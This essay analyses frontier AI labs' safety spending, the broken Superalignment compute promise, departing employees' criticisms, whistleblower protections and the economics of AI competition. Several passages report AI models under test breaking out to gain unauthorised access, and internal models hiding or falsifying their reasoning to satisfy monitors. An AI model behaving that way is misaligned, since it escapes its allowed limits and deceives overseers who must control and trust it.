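Gao replied that in a positive-sum trade, each side gives up something it can spare for something it values more. The capability side loses some compute and salary money, which slows it slightly. The safety side gets to hire good researchers and do a great deal of work, and in exchange the lab gets some good publicity and perhaps slightly better models. He also doubted that publicity could explain much of the spending, because a lab could get more goodwill by using AI to cure cancer. He added that the safety work has to be good, because useless research is a waste whoever pays for it.

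Ruthenis and Gao both expect a lab to fund safety research that hardly slows it down and to resist research that requires large sacrifices. They disagree mainly about how much the first kind can improve safety. Ruthenis thinks it changes nothing important, while Gao thinks it could include work that makes a large difference.

An economic model supports Gao on this point, with some important conditions. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The lab can therefore give safety more compute by serving customers less, without delaying any new capability. In the model's main case, a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe falls to 51 per cent if the lab takes compute from customers and does most of the extra safety work early. A 25 per cent chance falls to 14 per cent. Both results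 are within one percentage point of those from the best rule tested that also takes compute from capability research.

In principle, then, moving compute from customer services to safety research can reduce risk a lot without delaying new capabilities. The remaining risks are still terrible, though, and Gan's model assumes that safety research produces knowledge that makes AI less dangerous. It also assumes a regulator who minimises risk within limits on lost services and delay, whereas a lab choosing for itself might prefer to keep its paying customers. Taking the compute from capability research instead has an additional benefit in the model, because it gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives. Extra chips can't always replace that time, since some steps in safety research must happen in sequence.

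### The Superalignment promise

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. It promised the team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured up to then, over the next four years. Less than a year later, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to the promised amount. It got a much smaller share through OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between reviews, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote publicly that his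 team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

The promise was also vague. One of the sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent in each, or almost nothing until the last. Because it covered only the compute secured by July 2023, its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company added more. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on compute grows about threefold a year. If its compute had grown at that rate, 5 per cent of the original amount would have been 5 per cent of the total in the first year, 1.7 per cent in the second and 0.6 per cent in the third. Even on the most generous reading, the share would have fallen from 20 per cent to below 7 per cent after one year.

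This is a problem for Gao's view, because on most readings the promise required only the kind of small sacrifice that he expects a lab to accept. The refusals of flex compute are especially hard to explain as a way to protect the release schedule, unless the requests were very large. They fit Ruthenis's view better, though he too expects labs to fund safety work when it is cheap.

Gao called the episode very unfortunate and said it reflected badly on OpenAI. He argued that breaking the promise also hurt the company, because the bad publicity far outweighed anything it had gained by making the promise. A company acting purely in its own interest, he said, would have promised nothing, promised less or kept its word. He blamed the crisis of November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, fired Altman and the company then rehired him.

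Five of the sources said the team's problems with compute got worse after that crisis, which supports Gao's explanation. Another said the problems had existed from the start. If so, the crisis doesn't fully explain them. The sources also said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. That resembles the companies Jackall studied, where people's success depended on powerful patrons. A team that needs a patron to get what the company owes it is in a weak position, even when everyone would gain from the deal.

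The timing mattered too, because OpenAI got its publicity on the day it announced the team but owed the compute over four years. Once the company had the publicity, the team could enforce the promise only by complaining in public or resigning. A clear annual figure that outsiders could check would have made the promise much harder to break.

### What labs spend on safety now

Counting published papers gives little idea of how a lab divides its effort. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that labs keep most of their work on language model capabilities private, so safety makes up a larger share of what they publish than of what they do. Staff numbers can also mislead. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people when it closed, out of a little over 1,000 at the company, but other teams had safety researchers too.

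Compute is easier to measure. Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). In September 2026 the company published figures on its own compute use in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and said it planned to embed outside evaluators in the company to monitor such figures.

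About 6 per cent of Anthropic's research and development compute went to safety research in one week of July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12 per cent. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative because they exclude work that improves both safety and capabilities, and the compute that runs its safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous uses. It added that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure its whole safety effort.

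Six per cent is very close to Gao's example. By Greenblatt's formula, it would slow Anthropic's capability progress by about 2.7 per cent, or ten days a year. That is good evidence that a lab will give safety research a meaningful amount of compute without making a promise as large as OpenAI's. It can't show that Ruthenis is wrong, since he expects labs to give this much when it slows them so little. A better test would be whether Anthropic keeps giving safety research this share when compute is scarce or a rival pulls ahead.

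### Which safety measures are cheap?

Of the different kinds of safety work, research competes least with capability work. Safety researchers can study how a model works, or try new training methods on smaller models, while capability teams carry on. Research can get in the way if it needs the newest model at the same time as everyone else, but most of it can run alongside other work.

Monitoring tools also fit, although they can use a lot of compute. OpenAI's new system for monitoring its riskiest training and tests adds about 20 per cent to the compute used by whatever it covers, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Covering a quarter of a lab's research would add 5 per cent to the compute the lab needs for research. If the system covered all of the research and the lab bought no more chips, progress would fall by nearly 8 per cent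 under Greenblatt's formula, about half the loss from the two-week stops.

Monitoring needn't interrupt much work or occupy many people. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's real-time monitor blocked about one in every 47,000 actions by its AI agents in August 2026. A second system, which reviews actions afterwards, flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and sent the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers.

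Long tests before release delay it because they can't start until the model is finished, and holding a model back is a deliberate delay. Requirements in the middle of training can delay a lab just as much. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a lab should have to produce structured safety documents before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. This requirement adds little delay if the team can write most of the documents during the previous run, but training has to wait if the team must run new experiments first.

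Safety measures that use few resources can reduce the resources that others need. Suppose safety researchers use their 5 per cent of the compute to build automatic tests that do two weeks of checking in three days. In the earlier example, where all capability work stops for testing, the progress lost would fall from 16.7 per cent to about 4 per cent. Managers who refused the longer tests might accept the shorter ones. Capability teams would then have a selfish reason to want the safety team to succeed, and Gao's trade would be worth more than the publicity.

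But some of the problems that safety research finds will take time to address. If a monitor catches a model hiding its mistakes, the lab has to find out why, fix the problem and test the model again. Sometimes earlier research will have already produced a fix, and the release can go ahead on schedule. When it hasn't, the lab has to choose between delaying the release and releasing the model with the problem, even if the safety team has a larger share of the compute.

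## What do employees' accounts show about lab culture?

Employees' accounts are the best evidence of a lab's culture. When a test finds a serious fault shortly before a launch, outsiders usually learn only what the company did next, while staff also know who objected, how managers answered and whether anyone lost a promotion over it. The quality of these accounts varies. Named insiders risk their reputations, and readers can judge what they were in a position to see. Anonymous sources may speak more freely, but readers have to trust the reporter who chose them. A good survey can measure how common a view is. Outside ratings can be used to compare companies, though they rely largely on what companies disclose.

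### Zarkesh's letter

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), one of the most detailed accounts, describes how a company of sincere people could make an AI race worse. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to train models to operate computers, and later led a team that built tools for its researchers. He resigned in about August 2026, partly because he no longer felt confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better.

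Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's founders sincerely believed the world would be better off if the people developing AGI understood its risks and would make real sacrifices to avoid them. He also thinks the company selects altruistic employees, and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But if Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead starts to look like altruism, even when that means compromising on safety. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case seemed to have to be for any decision that risked falling behind.

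A made-up example shows how this could happen without greed. Suppose a lab cares only about how much good AGI does. It values its own success at 10 and its rival's at 2, because it expects the rival to use AGI badly. If the lab is careful, it has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first, and the average result is worth 6. If it cuts corners, that chance rises to 70 per cent, but there is a 10 per cent risk of a disaster that leaves everyone with 0. The average is then 6.84, so cutting corners looks like the altruistic choice. If the lab valued its rival's success at 8, the average would be 9 for being careful and 8.46 for cutting corners.

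The lab's actions therefore depend on its opinion of its rival, and Zarkesh thinks a lab that is already racing can't form that opinion impartially. The more charitably Anthropic's staff view their competitors, the harder it is for them to justify their own acceleration on safety grounds. He worries that this gives the company an incentive to stay pessimistic about other labs' intentions, especially Altman's and OpenAI's. Staff are then more comfortable seeing a rival's step towards safety as a competitive tactic than as a change of heart. In the stag hunt, two labs can race because each wrongly expects the other to, and the incentive Zarkesh describes might make that mistake last.

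Zarkesh describes the same pressure on individuals. He says people whose identities rest on being altruistic find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. He felt this himself as he saw competitors come to share many of Anthropic's concerns, and he didn't realise how much he had been rationalising until he left.

As evidence, he describes how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first its leaders weren't sure it should do capability research. Later they planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually they came to see it as desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He also cites two safety policies that he says the company abandoned because of competition. It reversed a decision to end "zero data retention", under which it doesn't store certain customers' data, and it removed a commitment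 to pause capability work unilaterally under certain conditions.

Zarkesh credits Anthropic with publishing valuable alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), setting precedents for safety and transparency, working with politicians on regulation and raising awareness of the risks. More recently, it embedded outside evaluators, delayed its next large training run and moved a substantial number of capability researchers to safety, steps he calls meaningful sacrifices. He still finds the company's overall effect hard to justify. He thinks the company sped up the race by advancing the frontier, pressuring OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese developers, who train their models on the outputs of stronger ones. He also believes its "dogmatic and hawkish" views of competitors and China have held back cooperation.

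### An olive branch or a tactic?

The letter's main example of a missed chance to cooperate dates from November 2026, when OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text during pretraining, and suggested using them to help set limits on AI development. Labs guard these figures closely. Zarkesh called the disclosure "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate.

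He admits that OpenAI may expect to benefit from limits based on perplexity. Perplexity is also a very rough measure of danger, because later training and safety filters affect what a model will do. But every possible mechanism has faults and favours someone, so staff at a lab that distrusts its rivals can always find a reasonable objection. They may not be able to tell whether they object because the mechanism is bad or because their lab would lose its lead.

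Amodei's essay on pacing appeared shortly before Zarkesh finished revising the letter. According to the Chinese news report *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (新智元, 2026), the essay was 4,033 words long and discussed OpenAI's disclosure in one sentence. Zarkesh found this dismissive, but the sentence praised the disclosure as a step towards a measure of capability, so it is weak evidence of hostility.

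IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) reports that Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, wants Amodei and Altman to talk to each other more and urges his former colleagues to meet more people from outside the company. He used to describe Anthropic's culture as a "hive mind", but did not realise that its distrust might be making enemies of its most important peers. He still thinks there are historical reasons for the distrust of OpenAI, but now believes he was too prejudiced against Altman.

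Anthropic declined to comment on the letter (Faisal, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*). But Amodei had defended the company's strategy a month earlier in a reply to another critic, Nathan Calvin, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises the standard for everyone by showing that AI can be built responsibly. He says he has learned repeatedly that this works far better when the company is at the frontier. He also argues that Anthropic's costly safety measures of the past year, such as its strong safeguards against biological weapons, far outweigh Calvin's complaints.

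Zarkesh agrees that a strong position brings influence, but he doubts that Anthropic can lead by example when it has alienated the people it hopes to influence. One of Calvin's complaints, that Anthropic had commented "you can't do safety from second place", supports this doubt. A company that means that comment literally can't accept any agreement that might make it lose the lead. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

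The letter is good evidence about how people inside Anthropic reason, because Zarkesh worked among them for almost two years. It is weaker evidence about the company's effect on China or OpenAI, which he couldn't observe from his job. He also left before Anthropic delayed its training run in November, a decision that is harder to explain if his argument is right.

### Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

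Jacob Coxon described Anthropic similarly when he resigned on 8 September 2026, after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints his statement, in which he accuses both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon thinks many people at OpenAI haven't deeply absorbed what is at stake for civilisation. He thinks people at Anthropic have, but that they believe no one else will act responsibly and so feel they must get there first despite the risk.

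Zarkesh may have read Coxon's statement before publishing his own letter eleven weeks later, so the two accounts can't be treated as fully independent. But both men had worked on making models more capable and were criticising a race they had helped to run. Neither was a safety researcher asking for a larger budget.

Two people who still worked at Anthropic confirmed part of what Coxon said, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He also said that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because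 of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

These replies are valuable because most criticism comes from former employees. Hubinger and Marks could have lost their jobs for making claims, under their own names, that embarrassed their employer. The replies also show that Anthropic tolerates some blunt public dissent, at least from senior staff. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) gives a milder example from OpenAI. Hours before Coxon's statement, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research there, wrote that he was wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast.

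According to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Amodei told the television interviewer Anderson Cooper after Coxon's resignation that Coxon wasn't mainly concerned about Anthropic, and Coxon disavowed this almost immediately. But Coxon had said that he didn't believe Anthropic was currently cutting corners on safety, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Coxon's two statements are compatible because he thinks it is irresponsible for a private company to enter this race at all, and that even a careful one may come under pressure to accept more risk to avoid falling behind.

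Although he resigned, Coxon has some hope for cooperation between American labs. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that models under test had broken out and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Fortune, 2026). He thinks such incidents have made agreements between the labs more feasible, though he doubts the world is on track to prevent a global race.

### Fears about unreleased models

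*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) gave a darker picture in November, drawing on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. They said these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it to satisfy human monitors.

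Some staff thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Several employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, or felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly.

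Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, so it's unlikely that one aggrieved team invented the dispute. But their accounts don't establish how many people "many employees" refers to. The two companies employ thousands, and a reporter looking for worried staff will find them. Some of the sources also worked outside the companies.

The complaint about executives is hard to reconcile with what named insiders say. Marks wrote that the more senior an employee is, the more concerned they are. Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but speak more calmly to the press. Perhaps the leaders worry about extinction in general but don't hear how badly recent tests went. Or they may understand fully and continue because they think a rival would do worse, which employees could mistake for not understanding.

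### The right to warn

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticise the company. Under its exit papers, they could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped these terms in May 2024 after press reports about them.

That June, current and former lab employees published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, they said that confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation had kept them from raising legitimate safety concerns. In July, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements broke federal securities law.

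The letter's organisers offered few details of actual danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said the company was "recklessly racing" to be first. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that his only specific complaint in the accompanying news coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. Platformer's scepticism is fair, but we would also expect vague warnings from people whose contracts forbid them to give details.

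Staff have more protection now. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers the safety and social impact of its technology as well as ordinary misconduct. It allows anonymous reports and forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked other companies about their policies, Z.ai declined to answer. Anthropic and xAI said they had policies but kept them private, so outsiders can't tell whether those policies protect anyone.

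California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees who report violations of that law or specific, substantial dangers to public health or safety (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The European Union's AI Act also protects whistleblowers, and US senators from both parties introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*.

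These rules suit an engineer who finds that her company has hidden a failed test. They would do less for someone like Zarkesh or Coxon, who objected to a legal strategy that the company describes openly. No law stops a manager from giving the interesting projects to someone more enthusiastic. Staff already feared something like this in March 2024. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a government-commissioned report from that month that found serious concern about safety at leading labs. Sumability's brief summary, *AI Lab Workers Flag Safety Gaps as U.S. Policies Lag*, adds that employees expected to lose influence if they spoke out.

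### Can responsible people make an irresponsible company?

Nearly every account, including French-Owen's friendly one, describes well-meaning colleagues. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* argues that this should not reassure anyone. In purely financial terms, bankruptcy and human extinction are equally bad for a company's owners, because either would leave the company worth nothing to them. A company that followed its financial interests would therefore accept a significant risk of extinction in return for more revenue.

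Suppose a company is worth $100 billion if it is careful. If it rushes, it has a 90 per cent chance of being worth $120 billion and a 10 per cent chance of ending the world. The average value of rushing is $108 billion, so rushing looks better financially. Almost no employee would accept a 10 per cent chance of everyone dying in exchange for a 20 per cent rise in the share price, but there are several ways the company could end up rushing anyway.

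One is selective hiring. If people who think AI is very dangerous refuse to apply, or interviewers find them a poor "cultural fit", the staff will sincerely underestimate the risk. Hubinger's estimate shows that Anthropic doesn't exclude pessimists. But a company could select for the belief that it is the right company to take the risk, a belief that Zarkesh and Coxon both found at Anthropic. Someone who thinks that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic makes matters worse is unlikely to apply.

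Companies can also divide information between teams. For example, one team might know that a model sometimes evades its monitor, another that a planned product will give the model access to customers' files, and a third that a better monitor is two months away. Each fact alone seems manageable. Rules meant to keep secrets from rivals can stop the three teams from sharing what they know, so nobody learns enough to object.

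Even when a warning travels upwards, people may soften it on the way. Suppose a researcher tells her manager that she sees a 20 per cent chance of a serious failure, and the manager, not wanting to seem alarmist, reports 16 per cent. If two more managers each cut the figure by a fifth, the chief executive hears about 10 per cent, half the researcher's estimate. Jackall's managers, who advanced by avoiding blame, would have had good reason to cut it by more.

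The last obstacle is coordination. Suppose a launch can't go ahead if 100 engineers refuse to work on it, and 300 would refuse if they were sure that enough others would too. An engineer who refuses alone may lose her job without stopping the launch, so all 300 keep working. Petitions such as *Pacing the Frontier* help by creating the kind of common knowledge that Schulman described.

Lab employees can act together. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board brought Altman back, and he returned. But their shares gave them a reason to join in. Refusing to launch a profitable model on grounds of conscience would go against their financial interests, and there is no comparable example of staff doing that.

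The argument shows that good employees are not enough to make a company trustworthy. It doesn't show how irresponsible any particular lab is, because owners and founders may care about more than money. Outsiders should therefore give more weight to how bad news reaches a lab's leaders and who can stop a launch than to how sincere its researchers seem.

### Surveys, departures and grades

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has designed an anonymous survey that could test some of these claims, for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. To keep out impostors, AIWI recruits through channels where it can check people's identities and asks about trivial details that only insiders would know. The survey's value will depend on who answers, because worried employees may be more likely to take part in a whistleblowing group's survey, and frightened ones less likely.

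A 2022 poll of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites suggests that the fears inside labs aren't unusual in the field. The typical respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate is therefore not far from what many researchers outside the frontier labs thought four years earlier.

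About half of OpenAI's safety researchers, 14 out of roughly 30, left in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki. This fits what happened to the Superalignment team, but the figure doesn't separate people who left in protest from any who left for better offers or to start companies.

Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI with public announcements in one week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, was one of them and published a two-page letter with footnotes. Around the same time, OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, which was meant to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026).

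Zarkesh says that few people leave Anthropic. This could mean that most staff trust the company, or that the work is too interesting and the shares too valuable to give up. Most staff have also been there for less than two years, so it may be too early for many to have left.

The Future of Life Institute's grades are evidence that doesn't depend on who resigns. In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic received a C+, the highest overall grade, and OpenAI a C. Both received a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence makes the low grade plausible. The index mostly assesses policies, governance and disclosures, though, and a company can have an excellent policy on raising concerns that employees are afraid to use. Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows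 the labs closely, similarly considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

### Who speaks and who keeps quiet

People who resign over safety are, by definition, unhappier about it than most of those who stay. If 1,000 people work at a lab and five publish angry farewells, the other 995 may be content, or may agree with them but say nothing. Some leavers aren't hostile, including French-Owen and the Anthropic employee who left because of burnout. But even honest leavers have a reason to defend their decision. Zarkesh wrote that months of conversations had made him surer he was right to go. He would presumably find it painful to doubt that, just as he warned that Anthropic's staff find it painful to doubt their own work.

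Employees who own shares, however, have a financial reason to stay quiet. Suppose an employee owns shares worth $2 million, and her public warning would lower the price by 1 per cent. Speaking would cost her $20,000, which a conscientious person might accept. Under the kind of threat OpenAI used to make, she could have lost the whole $2 million. OpenAI no longer makes such threats, which removes the largest penalty, but current staff still depend on the company for future share grants, and former staff usually want its shares to keep their value.

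Secrecy makes the criticism that does become public hard to check. Coxon could say that his colleagues were afraid, but his statement doesn't name a test they skipped or a warning they ignored. Confidentiality protects companies from false accusations as well as true ones, but it also usually binds the people who could refute a claim. Readers must then judge by the speaker's character and seniority, which gives well-connected speakers an advantage.

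Nearly all these accounts also come from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute notes repeated conflicts between Google's managers and employees who raised ethical or scientific objections, but few people have described in similar detail what it is like to raise a safety concern at Meta, xAI or a Chinese lab. Anthropic may get so much criticism partly because it hires people who care about safety and lets them talk. A lab where nobody resigns in protest could have a better culture, or it could have hired only people who would never consider resigning in protest.

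## Is frontier AI a winner-take-all market?

In a winner-take-all market, the leader gets nearly all the rewards, even if it is only slightly better than its rivals. AI labs are competing for at least three prizes, and the competition could be winner-take-all for some of them but not others. Labs want revenue now and a lasting market position that would keep them profitable for decades. Some also hope for a decisive lead, an advantage too large for any rival to overcome, which a lab might gain by using AI to speed up its own AI research.

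One lab would take all of today's revenue if all customers wanted the same thing and could switch immediately to the best model. It would keep the market if its size kept it cheaper or better than any newcomer, or if customers found it hard to leave. To gain a decisive lead, a lab would need its AI to improve faster than rivals could copy the improvements. Easy switching therefore helps the lab with the best model now, but also helps any rival that later overtakes it.

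### Today's revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's was $10 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Their combined revenue therefore rose from about $5 billion to $27 billion, and Anthropic's share of it rose from under 30 per cent to over 60 per cent. OpenAI's quarterly revenue still grew by over $6 billion, whereas in a zero-sum contest it would have fallen.

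Anthropic and OpenAI count their revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for a model through Amazon's cloud service and Amazon keeps $20, a lab that reports gross revenue counts $100, while one that reports net revenue counts $80. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reports that Anthropic is understood to count some cloud sales gross, while OpenAI counts certain ones net. This makes Anthropic's lead look larger than it is, but it can't explain growth of nearly threefold at one company and twelvefold at the other.

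OpenAI's adjusted losses widened in the same quarter that its revenue reached $10bn (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Customers have gained more reliably. A 2026 OECD policy brief found that the price of using language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. Some customers' bills may have risen anyway, because AI agents use far more text per task.

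The market for running language models has also become less concentrated. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and 5,000 for two equal companies. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that this index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is equivalent to going from about two equal competitors to about five.

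Several labs can win at once partly because customers want different things. *State of AI* (2026) describes how software developers use OpenRouter, a service that gives them access to many companies' models. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic get much of the expensive, high-value work, while open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, get large volumes of cheaper work. Even very large price differences don't move all the demand from one group to the other. These developers can switch providers unusually easily. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out that many of them use several providers, while large companies that have built a model into their systems switch more slowly.

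The evidence supports the judgement in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that frontier AI is "unlikely to be a winner-take-all market". Two labs bidding for the same contract are still in a zero-sum contest over it. OpenAI recovered in the third quarter with new models and aggressive price cuts as Anthropic's growth slowed, so some business may well have moved between them.

### Rivals as owners and suppliers

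Some AI companies profit directly from their rivals' success. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Both sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's. Together they had invested roughly $51 billion and had a paper gain of about $260 billion.

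Suppose Google's Gemini takes business from Anthropic that investors had valued at $1 billion. Google loses $134 million through its shares in Anthropic, and it may also lose a fee if the customer was buying Anthropic's model through Google's cloud. Google still has good reason to want the business, but its contest with Anthropic is not strictly zero-sum. If Anthropic wins the same business from OpenAI instead, Google gains.

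Google and Amazon also supply Anthropic. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* describes a compute deal between Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI. A company can therefore pay for its own data centres with revenue from a rival's growth.

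These ties give the suppliers power, too. Sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces made up about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and may put their own need for compute first. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Amazon and Google can't outvote Anthropic's founders, because Anthropic's strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), but both companies could still give new chips to their own researchers first.

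### A lasting position

Investors in frontier AI companies are paying for much more than today's revenue. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) calculated the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need to justify valuations of $852 billion and $965 billion. If investors want a 15 per cent annual return and the companies eventually keep 25 per cent of their revenue as cash, the two would need combined revenue of $2.79 trillion in the tenth year. If investors accept 10 per cent and the companies keep 40 per cent, they would need $733 billion. In the 15 per cent case, about three quarters of each company's value comes from cash earned after year ten, so the valuations make sense only if both companies keep a strong position for a long time. Investors have since valued both companies even higher.

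This doesn't require a single winner. If customers spent $5 trillion a year on AI software and services by then, a figure Peterson uses as an illustration, the larger requirement would be 56 per cent of the market, so both companies could succeed and leave room for Google and others. If customers spent $3 trillion, the same requirement would be 93 per cent, and almost any success for a third company would disappoint some investors. Competition for a lasting position therefore becomes more zero-sum as the labs and their investors promise each other more.

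The strongest economic reason to expect concentration is the cost of staying at the frontier. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. Costs like these favour large companies, which can spread them over more customers. If training a model costs $10 billion, a lab with 100 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while a lab with 10 million has to recover $1,000. Korinek and Vipra (2024) write that the market might tip towards a few companies partly because of savings like these, which come both from size and from using one model for many purposes. The OECD adds that customers' data can help a leader improve its model, which brings in more customers.

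So far, though, no lab has kept the lead for long. The OECD found that the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in three years. A developer typically keeps its place in that group for only a few months. High costs seem to limit how many companies can compete, but not to give any one of them a lasting lead.

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay considers whether a lab with a tenth of the compute could make up the difference by using its chips more efficiently. Inventing better methods probably won't be enough, because richer labs can run more experiments and hire more of the best researchers. Copying other labs' methods helps, but the richer labs can copy too. Even a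 lab that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in that time.

Epoch AI concludes that labs with so little compute probably can't close the gap completely, but they have stayed surprisingly close. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, from Amazon, was about six months behind. A three-month lag may not matter to a customer who needs a model to sort invoices, but it could matter a great deal to a lab that hopes to be the first to automate its research.

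### Distillation

Poorer labs stay so close partly because of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A lab sends a rival's model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. The lab doesn't need the rival's code, weights or permission, and it doesn't have to discover for itself everything that went into the answers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), though distillation isn't itself illegal.

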